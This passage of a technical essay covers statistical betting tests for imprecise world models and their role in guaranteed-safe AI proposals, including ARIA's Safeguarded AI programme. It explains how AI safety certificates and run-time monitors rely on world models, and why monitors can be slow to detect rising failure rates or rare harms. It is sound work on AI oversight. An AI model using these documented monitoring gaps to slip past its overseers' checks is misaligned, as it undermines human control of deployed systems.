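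The bets from the previous example show why an interval can replace a coin toss. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.50 to 0.51. The sceptic can buy at 0.51 or sell at 0.50, but wanted to buy only at 0.50 or less and sell only above 0.50, so they make no bet.

### Tests that ignorant forecasters fail

In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni studied tests that use only the outcomes and forecasts so far to decide whether to reject a forecaster. They showed that if such a test rarely rejects the truth, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with high probability. They also found tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass. These tests use the forecaster's predictions for situations that have not arisen by the time of the verdict, so the tester needs the forecaster's complete theory, not just a forecast for each new day.

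Another reply is to test two forecasters against each other. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison can identify which one, unless both make nearly the same forecasts. The tester divides the probability the first forecaster gave to the observed outcomes by the probability the second gave. This ratio is the factor by which a sceptic would have multiplied their money by betting against the second forecaster. If the second forecaster is right, then by Ville's inequality the ratio ever reaches 20 with probability at most 0.05, however clever the ignorant rival is. If both forecasters are ignorant, the comparison may still pick a winner.

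A tester can also restrict which theories are eligible. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Weinstein and Rann Smorodinsky (2010) considered theories that somebody could learn from limited data and that then give sharp predictions, as standard statistical models do. The forecaster names a date by which they will have learned enough, and on that date commits to a forecast of everything that follows. Anyone who knows the true process passes this test, and an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass it. The bookkeeping forecaster relies on always being able to make one more adjustment, and the restriction excludes theories that allow this.

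The last reply is that a successful random strategy may be hard to compute, even though the minimax theorem shows that one exists. Lance Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a test that runs quickly but that, for some ways of producing the outcomes, an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving computationally hard problems. This result doesn't protect weaker tests. For example, Gupta and Ramdas's procedure passes a calibration test by keeping one small record per bin.

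### When the model is published first

Many imprecise models are complete programs or formulas that their makers can publish before any test data arrive. The sceptic can then read the model before choosing a betting strategy, and the makers cannot change the forecasts in response. Publishing the model first removes the advantage of Vovk and Shafer's forecaster, and it also prevents secret randomization unless the published program can draw new random numbers during the test.

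A published program can still respond to past outcomes, though. Gupta and Ramdas's procedure needs no secrets, so its author could publish it today and it would still be calibrated on next year's data. The sceptic has to look for information the procedure doesn't use, which in the train example is the weather. If the forecasts settle between 0.25 and 0.35, a sceptic who knows the weather and both true rates will multiply their money by twenty in about 50 days by buying tickets on wet days and selling them on dry ones.

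A tester who has the whole program can also run Olszewski and Sandroni's kind of test by feeding the program invented records and checking its forecasts. If it predicts rain with near certainty after a long run of wet days in the desert and after the same run in Scotland, it is probably following the record rather than modelling the weather.

Comparing a published model with a rival is still useful, because the comparison assumes nothing about how either of them works. Requiring that the program stop learning after some date is useful only if it learns at all. A constant forecast, such as 0.02 to 0.05 for the generator, meets that requirement from the start. Limits on computation matter least here, because the makers of a fixed model no longer have to work out a reply to the test.

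Publishing a vacuous model in advance, even by ten years, does not make it easier to refute, so the tester still has to compare it with narrower models on decisions where the difference matters.

The makers can also publish too many models. If someone publishes 1,024 programs, each predicting a different set of outcomes for ten yes-or-no events, one program will get all ten right. Its record will impress anyone who later sees only that program, even though its maker knew nothing. The tester therefore needs to know about every model the makers published, including those that failed.

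## Testing world models that respond to actions

So far, the forecasts have concerned outcomes that nobody could influence. The owner of a generator can influence whether it fails, for instance by servicing it, so a useful world model must give a forecast for each action the owner might take. A sceptic can still bet against such a model, but the log contains evidence only about the actions somebody took.

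### Interval Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each of these probabilities. Each state-action pair then has its own credal set of all distributions over the next state that respect the ranges.

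The following model (with invented figures) describes a generator that runs every day:

| State and action today | Ready tomorrow | Worn tomorrow | Failed tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready, run | 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Worn, run | 0 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Worn, service | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Failed, replace | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the owner wants to know how likely a ready generator is to fail within two days, in the worst case the model allows. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a simple method. Give each next state its lowest probability, then hand out what is left, starting with the worst state. In the first row the lowest probabilities add up to 0.94. Of the remaining 0.06, "failed" can take 0.01 and "worn" takes 0.05, which gives 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. On the second day, the worst-case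 probability of failure is 0.02 for a ready generator and 0.20 for a worn one that keeps running. The total is

$$0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.88 \times 0.02 = 0.0576.$$

If the owner services a worn generator, 0.05 replaces 0.20 and the total falls to 0.0426.

This calculation took the worst distribution in each row separately. Researchers imagine an opponent, called nature, who picks the distributions. They call a model rectangular if nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for another. The interval model is rectangular by definition. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that finding the worst case for a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) then means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which nature acts, so the usual algorithms work. Without any such assumption, the worst case is NP-hard even to approximate, according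 to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026).

Rectangularity makes worst-case estimates more cautious. Suppose the ranges reflect doubt about which oil is in the generator. Thick oil strains a ready generator but protects a worn one, giving failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10. With thin oil, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.20. The worst case can no longer combine 0.02 with 0.20, because they belong to different oils. If the owner keeps running a worn generator, the worst case is now thick oil, at 0.0476, compared with 0.0576 before.

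A model may also either require nature to keep the same distribution each time a state and action recur or let it change. These are the fixed and varying readings again, applied to each row of the table. Suilen and colleagues report a theorem by Garud Iyengar that the two readings give the same worst-case reward in a rectangular model if the agent and nature both use rules that depend only on the current state. A planner can therefore often ignore the difference, but it matters for testing because a log can refute the fixed reading without refuting the varying one.

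### Betting along a trajectory

To test the model, the sceptic sees the current state and action, then bets on the next state before anyone sees it. The gamble must have an upper expectation of at most 0 over the credal set for that state and action. If the model is true, the expected gain is never positive, whatever happened before and whatever the agent just did, so Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm rate as before.

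The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chose the action. The agent can follow a fixed schedule or learn as it goes, and the sceptic can even choose the actions. Successive states don't have to be independent either. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) makes the same point with a two-state Markov chain, where each piece of evidence only has to be valid given the past.

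Here is a log of 600 days, in which the owner never serviced the generator:

| State and action | Days | Then ready | Then worn | Then failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready, run | 438 | 396 | 36 | 6 |
| Worn, run | 120 | 0 | 84 | 36 |
| Worn, service | 0 | | | |
| Failed, replace | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

The first row agrees with the model. The second does not, since worn generators failed 30% of the time and the model allows at most 20%. Suppose the sceptic guessed this in advance and bet only on worn days, as if the rate were 0.30. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and each day without one by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, so the sceptic ends with

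$$1.5^{36} \times 0.875^{84} \approx 29.$$

That is enough to reject the model at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

A test can mislead when the agent acts on information that the log leaves out. Suppose a mechanic services a worn generator only after hearing it knock, and a knocking generator fails the next day with probability 0.15 even after a service. The log then shows a 15% failure rate after servicing, well above the model's 5%, and a sceptic betting against the model will win enough to reject it. The rejection is correct if the model is meant to hold whenever people decide to service, but it is a false alarm if the model is only meant to predict what servicing does to a typical worn generator. To test the second claim, the mechanic has to choose actions from the recorded history alone, or at random.

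### Combining evidence across states and actions

A sceptic who doesn't know where the model is wrong has to bet in several rows. Suppose they also bet on ready days, as if the failure rate were 0.04 rather than the model's maximum of 0.02. With 6 failures in 438 days, those bets turn 1 euro into less than 1 cent.

If the sceptic uses one account for the whole log, the results multiply, and the 29 shrinks to about 0.25. If they split the money equally between two accounts, one per row, the results average, and they end with 14.7. That is short of 20, but about 11 more worn days at the same failure rate would be enough to reach it. Both methods keep the false-alarm rate, because each describes a single bettor who never goes into debt. Multiplying works better when the model is slightly wrong everywhere. For example, if each of ten rows doubles the money, the result is 1,024 with multiplying,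 compared with 2 with averaging.

Keeping a separate account for each row also shows which rows are wrong. With *K* accounts that each start at 1, the sceptic can reject any row whose account reaches 20*K*, and the chance of wrongly rejecting even one row is at most 5%. Detecting a failure rate of 0.30 instead of 0.20 takes about 106 visits to the row with a single account, and only about 350 with 1,000 accounts. Getting enough visits may be the bigger difficulty, since the generator in the log was worn on only one day in five.

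Combining the accounts cannot help with the third row, where there was nothing to bet on. Every sceptic would end with the same wealth whatever range the model gave servicing. Yet the figure of 0.0426 for the policy of servicing worn generators relies on that row. Replacing the untested range with the vacuous one raises the worst case to 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.0176 = 0.1376, about three times as high. A log can therefore support a model's predictions for the policy that produced it but provide little evidence about a policy that someone hopes to adopt.

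The obvious remedy is to try the missing actions, which is easy in a simulator but can be dangerous elsewhere. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) choose actions that speed up learning, and they note that their method explores unsafe states by design.

### Intervals made of unrejected probabilities

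Kueffner and colleagues also use betting to build the intervals. For the worn generator, a sceptic bets separately against each candidate failure probability *q*, and the interval consists of every *q* that the sceptic has not yet rejected. If the failure probability is the same at every visit, Ville's inequality ensures that the interval contains it at all times, except with a small probability δ chosen beforehand.

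One convenient sceptic spreads the money evenly over all possible failure rates. After *k* failures in *n* visits, this sceptic's wealth against *q* is

$$M(q) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{n-k}},$$

and the interval contains every *q* for which *M*(*q*) is at most 1/δ. For 36 failures in 120 visits and δ = 0.05, it runs from about 0.18 to 0.44. The model's upper limit of 0.20 survives, because this sceptic makes only 3.1 against it, compared with 29 for the one who guessed 0.30 in advance.

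A standard interval for a sample of fixed size would be narrower, about 0.22 to 0.39. But people who learn such models usually collect data, compute the intervals, and collect more data if the intervals are too wide. Reusing the standard interval each time invalidates its guarantee, just as repeated checking invalidates the guarantee of an ordinary test. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work on the problem. Their corrected methods still needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool.

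A whole model needs many intervals, so the permitted error must be divided among them. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual practice of dividing it equally among all transitions. Dividing the 5% among 1,000 intervals widens the one for the worn generator to about 0.13 to 0.52. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that performance guarantees from such models became much more conservative as the environment grew.

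For a state and action with no visits, the learned interval is 0 to 1, which reflects complete ignorance, and the planner will treat the action accordingly. Events that never occurred are harder to handle. Suppose the generator might catch fire, and none of the 438 ready days led to a fire. By the formula above, the probability of a fire could still be as high as 0.02 a day. If the generator ran forever, any positive daily probability would make a fire certain eventually. Kueffner and colleagues therefore assume that the user knows which transitions are possible. They say that without that knowledge, or a known minimum for every non-zero probability, no finite sample can give a guarantee about the unlimited future. Intervals that include zero also complicate the proofs. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that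 checking a specification with such intervals becomes a kind of game and needs a special class of automata.

These intervals apply only if the failure probability is fixed. If a worn generator fails with probability 0.2 on its first 5,000 worn days and 0.4 on the next 5,000, the learned interval after all 10,000 days would be about 0.28 to 0.32, which contains neither probability. A modeler who wants a credal set for a changing process has to widen the interval on other grounds and test the result on later data.

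### Parameters that several states share

Sometimes the rows of a model share unknown quantities. In an example from Schnitzer and colleagues, a rover on Mars receives commands over two unreliable channels. The probability that a command arrives is a weighted average of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights that depend on the rover's position. Suppose we estimate from data that the first channel's reliability is between 0.80 and 0.90, and that the unweighted average of the two is between 0.80 and 0.82. The second channel's reliability must then be between 0.70 and 0.84. If a position uses only the second channel, the probability that a command arrives there is in the same range, even if the rover has never visited that position.

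This is one way to draw conclusions about states that nobody has visited, but those conclusions depend entirely on the assumed weights. The resulting model is also no longer rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge the set until the model can be solved efficiently. This keeps the guarantee but loses some precision.

A sceptic who bets row by row can't test whether the rows share a parameter. Suppose that ready generators fail at a rate of 0.02 and worn ones at 0.20. The model with the two oils allows each rate for its own row, so no bet on a single day has a positive expected value. If the oil might change from day to day, no test can do better, because each day shows only one row. But if the model assumes that one oil was used throughout, the sceptic can compute a likelihood ratio for the whole log against each oil and use the smaller one, as with the mechanic who allowed only two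 failure probabilities. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) studies the general problem of testing one set of fixed transition matrices against another, one observation at a time.

### Models built from parts

Engineers usually test a large system in parts and rarely as a whole. They then combine the results, which involves further assumptions.

Suppose a plant loses its cooling only if two pumps fail on the same demand, and each pump fails with probability 0.01 to 0.02. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.0001 to 0.0004. Without that assumption, the probability can be anything from 0 (if the failures never coincide) to 0.02 (if they always do), which makes the upper bound 50 times as high.

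Now suppose that one faulty power supply causes all the failures, so that both pumps fail together with probability 0.015. Each pump's own log records a failure rate of 1.5%, in the middle of its interval. Testing the pumps separately will never reveal that the plant loses its cooling almost 40 times as often as the model allows.

A log that records both pumps on the same demand quickly reveals the link between their failures. A sceptic who bets on joint failures as if their probability were 0.015 needs about 75 demands to reject the upper bound of 0.0004. If the link is weaker and both pumps fail together with probability 0.001, even a sceptic who knows that probability needs about 9,500 demands.

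Testing the independence assumption directly is faster. If the pumps are independent, the second pump's failure probability is still at most 0.02 after the first has failed. The sceptic can wait for the first pump to fail and then bet on the second as if its chance of failing were one half. A joint failure multiplies the sceptic's money by 25, so with the faulty power supply, one is enough to reject the assumption.

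Rejecting the combined model doesn't show which part of it is wrong. Suppose both pumps fail together with probability 0.0009. They could be independent and each fail with probability 0.03, in which case the intervals are wrong. Or each could fail with probability 0.015, with both failing together four times as often as they would if they were independent. Separate accounts for the two pumps can help distinguish these cases. An account that bets on a rate of 0.03 against the limit of 0.02 needs about 1,350 demands, compared with 13,000 for an account that bets on joint failures. If the joint account grows large and the other two don't, the independence assumption is probably wrong. With 20 parts, however, there are 190 pairs that might be dependent, before counting larger groups.

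Two pumps from the same factory may share a parameter, the unknown failure probability *p*, and still fail independently. The probability that both fail is then *p*², and the range from 0.0001 to 0.0004 is correct.

### Models of only part of the world

A model can also be incomplete by design, making predictions about the pumps but not the weather. A credal set can express this by fixing some features of the distribution and leaving the rest open.

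Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, defines an incomplete model as a convex set of distributions over entire infinite sequences of observations. In one example, the observations are 0s and 1s, and each odd-numbered observation repeats the one before it. The model does not constrain the even-numbered observations, however complicated their pattern. Another model requires each of three outcomes to have a probability of at least 0.1 in every round. This covers any process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

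Several incomplete models can be true of the same process. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts, with probability 1, come ever closer to satisfying every true model on the list. This holds even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses the features that the models leave open.

The proof uses betting to construct forecasts rather than to test them. Each model on the list has gamblers who bet against the forecaster whenever its forecasts disagree with the model, and who are sure to profit in the long run if the model is true. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers together cannot make a net profit. No gambler can then make unlimited money, so the forecasts must stop disagreeing with any true model. Vovk and Shafer's forecaster used the same method to pass tests without learning anything, but here the forecaster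 does learn, because some of the gamblers bet according to a true model.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not account for the computation required. The forecasts are also precise even on questions that no true model addresses, where they need not mean anything.

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a related problem in which the learner can name several labels at once. The answer is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Naming every label is therefore a mistake whenever the true hypothesis rules one out. For any class of hypotheses, the smallest achievable number of mistakes in *N* rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, either constant, proportional to √*N*, or proportional to *N*.

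### Learning to act with credal sets as hypotheses

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which extends these ideas to agents that act. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of exact hypotheses and assumes that one of them is true. This assumption is implausible for an agent in the physical world, because the world is more complicated than anything the agent can compute. An infra-Bayesian learner's hypotheses each give a credal set for each action, and the learner needs only one hypothesis to be true.

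Let *h*(*a*) be the credal set that hypothesis *h* gives for action *a*, and let *r* be the reward. The value of the hypothesis is the best expected reward that an agent can guarantee if *h* is true:

$$V_h = \max_a \min_{p \in h(a)} E_p(r).$$

The learner's regret after *T* rounds is *TV*ₕ minus its expected total reward, where *h* is a true hypothesis that the learner was not told. Suppose an owner can call one of two repair crews for each job. Crew A succeeds with probability 0.6 to 0.9 and crew B with probability 0.70 to 0.75. Crew B offers the better guarantee, so *V*ₕ is 0.70, and the learner has no regret if it averages 70 successes in 100 jobs.

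This standard is modest. If crew A actually succeeds 90% of the time, a learner that always calls crew B has no regret but misses about a fifth of the successes it could have had. The usual alternative compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reject that comparison because, in some environments with states, it would make every learner's regret grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

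A richer list of hypotheses makes the standard stricter. If the learner's list also contains the hypothesis "crew A succeeds at least 85% of the time", and it is also true, a learner with low regret for every true hypothesis must average close to 0.85. So when no precise hypothesis is true, the learner ends up with at least the highest reward guaranteed by any true hypothesis on its list. It doesn't need to find out how the world works, or even which hypotheses are true. If only the vacuous hypothesis is true, the learner is guaranteed only the worst possible reward.

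Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds of this kind for bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions and nothing carries over between rounds except what the agent has learned. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The average number of people who leave a certain neighbourhood is constant but unknown, and how they divide between the beach and the cinema can depend unpredictably on the weather, the films and the lights. The city can still learn light settings that do well for the worst possible division. Its regret after *N* days grows roughly as √*N*, so its average regret per day halves each time the number of days quadruples.

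Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class of problems. Their learner gets its forecasts from a betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor, much like the gamblers in the 2017 paper. For a list of 1,000 hypotheses, they prove that the total error relative to any true hypothesis stays below about 10.6 with probability 95%, however many rounds there are. (The error in one round is the expected squared Hellinger distance from the forecast to the hypothesis's credal set, which is never more than 1.)

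Accuracy in this sense is not enough for good decisions. Suppose a true hypothesis puts an action's average reward at 0.7 or more, the actual reward is 0.8, and the forecasts stay at 0.9. The forecasts are consistent with the hypothesis but overestimate the reward in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the forecast reward exceeds the actual reward. This keeps the total overestimate from growing faster than about √*T*.

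They apply the method to robust Markov decision processes whose credal sets the agent has to learn. With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps each, the regret is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T},$$

up to constants and logarithms, if the rewards are scaled so that no policy can guarantee more than 1 per episode. The previous best bound grew as *T*^(2/3). The new one is still loose for practical purposes. With 3 states, 2 actions and episodes of 30 days, it says something useful only after 48,600 episodes, or about 4,000 years, if we ignore the constants. A learner may do much better than its bound, but an owner could not rely on that.

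There is also no fast algorithm for this general method. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case that can be solved in polynomial time, with regret that again grows roughly as √*T*. In this case, actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. Nature can choose any distribution over outcomes whose average satisfies the equations.

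Kosoy and Pathak start from a simpler algorithm, whose regret grows roughly as *T*^(2/3). The algorithm keeps a region of pairs of action and average outcome that it treats as possible. It picks the action with the best worst case in this region, repeats it for a while, and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside. The region may never grow to include everything the true equations allow, because nature may never use some of its options. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the learner loses nothing by ignoring these unused options. They also prove that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard.

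## Credal world models in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

An infra-Bayesian learner improves by making mistakes. That is acceptable for adjusting a city's traffic lights, but some AI systems could do serious damage with a single mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should prove such a system safe before anyone uses it. The proof relies on a world model, so it may be worthless if the model is false.

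### A proof relative to a world model

The guaranteed safe AI approach has three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally with a proof that a simple program can check.

Suppose a hospital will let an AI system manage its backup power only if the chance of a generator failure within ten demands is at most 50%. The world model gives each demand a failure probability of 0.02 to 0.05, whatever happened before. The generator then starts all ten times with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the worst-case chance of a failure is about 40%. This is below the 50% limit, so the system is certified.

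The verifier has proved only that if the failure probability never exceeds 0.05, the chance of a failure is at most 40%. Checking the proof cannot establish whether that condition is true. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Even flawless proofs would not protect against such attacks, because the model left those properties out.

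They therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters for the specification. Where feasible, it should also overapproximate, which means allowing for at least everything that could really happen. A credal model does this if its set is valid. They rank the possible sources of a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Source of the world model |
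|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

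Developers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling its sensors more rigorously than they model the people around it. Level 5 is equivalent to the vacuous forecast. No observation can refute it, but it can be used to verify only specifications that don't depend on the world, such as "the controller never outputs a number above 10", so it can't be used to verify "nobody gets hurt".

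The list includes one kind of test, at Level 2. Developers can check whether the generator gives enough credence to existing human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. This compares models with other models, so it can't reveal an error that scientists share.

### Sets of possible behaviours

The framework's clearest use of sets is in modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a highly accurate, inspectable model of human behaviour, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

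Suppose a self-driving car's model allows pedestrians to do anything except move faster than 12 metres per second, about the top speed of the best sprinters. A pedestrian 30 metres from the road needs at least 2.5 seconds to reach it. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour can brake to a standstill in about 2 seconds, so we can prove that it can stop before the pedestrian gets there if it reacts at once, without predicting what the pedestrian will do.

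This kind of set is also easy to refute. If the car classes someone on a fast electric scooter as a pedestrian and records a speed of 15 metres per second, that one observation refutes the set, because every distribution in it gives that speed probability 0.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of physics would need Knightian uncertainty. Whether a new molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws. Researchers have to infer such facts from data, and the world model should account for the uncertainty that remains.

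### An allowance for model error

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex for any model of this kind to be accurate. Part of their reply is that the guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

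$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A model that is right 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001) gives only about 37% assurance over 1,000 steps. To keep 99% assurance, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

The formula also holds only if the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far, stays below ε. An overall error rate of 0.001 per step is not enough, because every run of 1,000 steps could contain exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any step, and the assurance would then be zero.

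We can express this allowance as a credal set. At each step, we put weight 1 − ε on the model's prediction and leave the remaining ε open, just as the blood-group forecast left a third of its weight open. In the worst case, the open part always leads immediately to harm, so the probability of avoiding harm for *n* steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The example takes ε as given, but testers would have to determine it. If every error were visible when it happened, about 3,000 error-free steps would support ε = 0.001 at the 95% level, and about 300,000 would support ε = 0.00001. When the model gives probabilities, an error may not be visible at any single step, so testers again have to collect evidence over many rounds.

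### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million attempt to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, was the programme's original director. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" workflow in which AI models would help people write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. Nobody would deploy a controller until a proof checker had accepted its certificate.

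The guarantee was meant to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour under every one of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, which is a bound on an upper probability. Dalrymple wanted the modelling language to combine ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution. The candidate semantics represented each model as a closed convex set of distributions. The probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than 1, to allow for processes that never finish. Dalrymple noted that Kosoy and Appel had independently arrived at much the same structure in their work on infra-Bayesianism.

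In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning arm. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the arm's £18 million budget to tools for writing models and checking proofs. The cancelled work had included training AI models to build world models from measurements and scientific papers and to update them as new data came in, which was the part of the plan most directly concerned with fitting models to the world.

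Nora Ammann, the current director, wrote version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It keeps the combination of Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and includes imprecise probabilistic models among the kinds of system the programme hopes to learn to verify. But the programme starts with cybersecurity, where AI's growing ability to attack makes the need urgent. Ammann also considers an international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than Dalrymple did, and puts more weight on making society resilient.

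Starting with software postpones the statistical problem. Proving that a program is secure for every possible input does not require predicting what attackers will send, and most of the remaining assumptions concern hardware, which people can test by attacking the system. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attack by testers, including on a helicopter. For later targets, such as power grids and epidemics, the limits in a credal set will have to come from data.

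### The missing statistical test

Neither version of the thesis specifies a statistical test for a credal model. Both call for run-time monitoring, which means checking incoming observations against the world model while the system operates. Dalrymple wanted the monitor to focus on the propositions that the safety proof relies on. But neither version defines when observations count as consistent with a model, which a test of a credal set must do. The original thesis also included a plan for teams in each application area to design evaluations of predictive models, but it did not specify how to score a model that predicts a set.

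In the main text of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate, but they too give no rule for what counts as one.

A test might still come from ARIA-funded research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists 22 theory projects, including one on learning theory led by Vanessa Kosoy, and lists imprecise probability among the teams' areas of expertise. The teams' shared task is to define languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. None of the 22 titles mentions testing a model against data, though a title is weak evidence of what a project will produce. The betting tests described earlier would suit monitoring well, because operators can check them after every observation.

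### What a rejection does to a certificate

The hospital's world model is the one that the generator log refuted, with 70 failures in 1,000 demands. An ordinary 95% interval for a fixed failure probability runs from about 0.055 to 0.088, so the engineers might raise the model's upper bound from 0.05 to 0.09. The worst-case chance of a failure in ten demands then rises from 40% to

$$1 - 0.91^{10} \approx 0.61.$$

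This exceeds the hospital's limit of 50%, so the system loses its certificate. If the limit had been 70%, a new proof would have succeeded, but someone would still have had to produce it. The old proof no longer applies because its premise is false, though its reasoning contains no mistake.

If the engineers have been checking the log as it grew, they need to choose the new bound using a wider interval that allows for repeated checks. Its upper end is about 0.104, which makes the worst case 67%. Both intervals assume a fixed probability, so the engineers have to add a further margin if it can vary.

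Some rejections of the model do not invalidate the certificate. If the generator failed only 1% of the time, a sceptic would eventually refute the lower bound of 0.02, but the proof uses only the upper bound. The monitor can therefore bet only against the upper bound, which would have doubled its final wealth in the generator log.

Dalrymple lists supermartingales among the certificates that the programme might use. A supermartingale certificate gives every state a non-negative score, with a proof that the expected score after the next step never exceeds the current one under any distribution in the credal set. If the score starts at 0.05 and is at least 1 in every harmful state, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching harm to 0.05. A sceptic can test the certificate by betting that the score will rise, because the model implies that such a bet has no expected profit. The bet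 tests little beyond what the certificate needs, since the safety bound holds as long as the score doesn't rise on average in any state the system can reach, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state when a monitor raises an alarm, because switching off a controller can be unsafe, as in a moving car. In their self-driving example, the backup has a more modest specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions. If the backup's credal set contains the main model's set, the backup's certificate may remain valid after evidence refutes the main model. Developers can also certify a system for a limited period and shut it down unless they can verify it again, so the proof has to cover fewer steps.

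However, a monitor can be slow to detect a high failure rate, especially if the system performs well at first. The sceptic who bets as if the failure rate were 7% needs about 800 demands to reach a wealth of 20 if that is the true rate from the start. If the generator instead fails 3% of the time for 1,000 demands and then deteriorates to 7%, the sceptic loses nearly everything during the first 1,000 demands and needs about 3,600 more to reach 20. A sceptic who kept a tenth of the money aside and started betting with it at demand 1,000 would need only about 1,400 more. Monitors for systems that wear out should therefore start new bets at regular intervals.

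### When the harm is rare

Generator failures happen often enough to be counted, but the harms that motivate guaranteed safe AI should almost never happen, so a bound on their probability is hard to test. Dalrymple's example specification requires a probability below 0.0001 that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

Suppose a certificate limits the chance of a catastrophe to 0.0001 per run, but the true chance is 0.001. A sceptic who guesses the true figure multiplies their money by 10 at each catastrophe and loses about 0.09% of it in each harmless run. Dividing log 20 by the growth rate, as before, gives about 2,100 runs, including about two catastrophes. The last catastrophe usually takes the sceptic's wealth well past 20, which raises the average to about 2,750 runs. So even when the risk is ten times the certified limit, the test usually succeeds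 only after the second or third catastrophe. People would surely investigate after the first, but the certificate would already have failed at its main purpose.

Supporting the bound takes longer. If the chance of a catastrophe in each run were 0.0001 or more, the probability of *n* harmless runs in a row would be at most 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 after about 30,000 runs. A system whose true risk is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing that many runs without a catastrophe, so a system has to be much safer than its certificate requires to pass reliably.

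This arithmetic also applies to simpler safety evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a vehicle with a failure rate of one in a million miles would drive that far without an intervention 37% of the time, and showing at the 95% level that the rate is lower would take three million miles without one. They add that the record might not predict future safety, because other drivers could become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

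Dalrymple's specification is also hard to test because it compares using the AI with doing nothing. A log can show that a patient died, but not whether the same patient would have lived without the AI. A long record without harm still supports the claim that the specification is met, because the record puts an upper limit on harm from all causes, including the AI. A catastrophe doesn't refute that claim unless the testers can estimate in some other way how many catastrophes would have happened anyway.

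### Testing precursors

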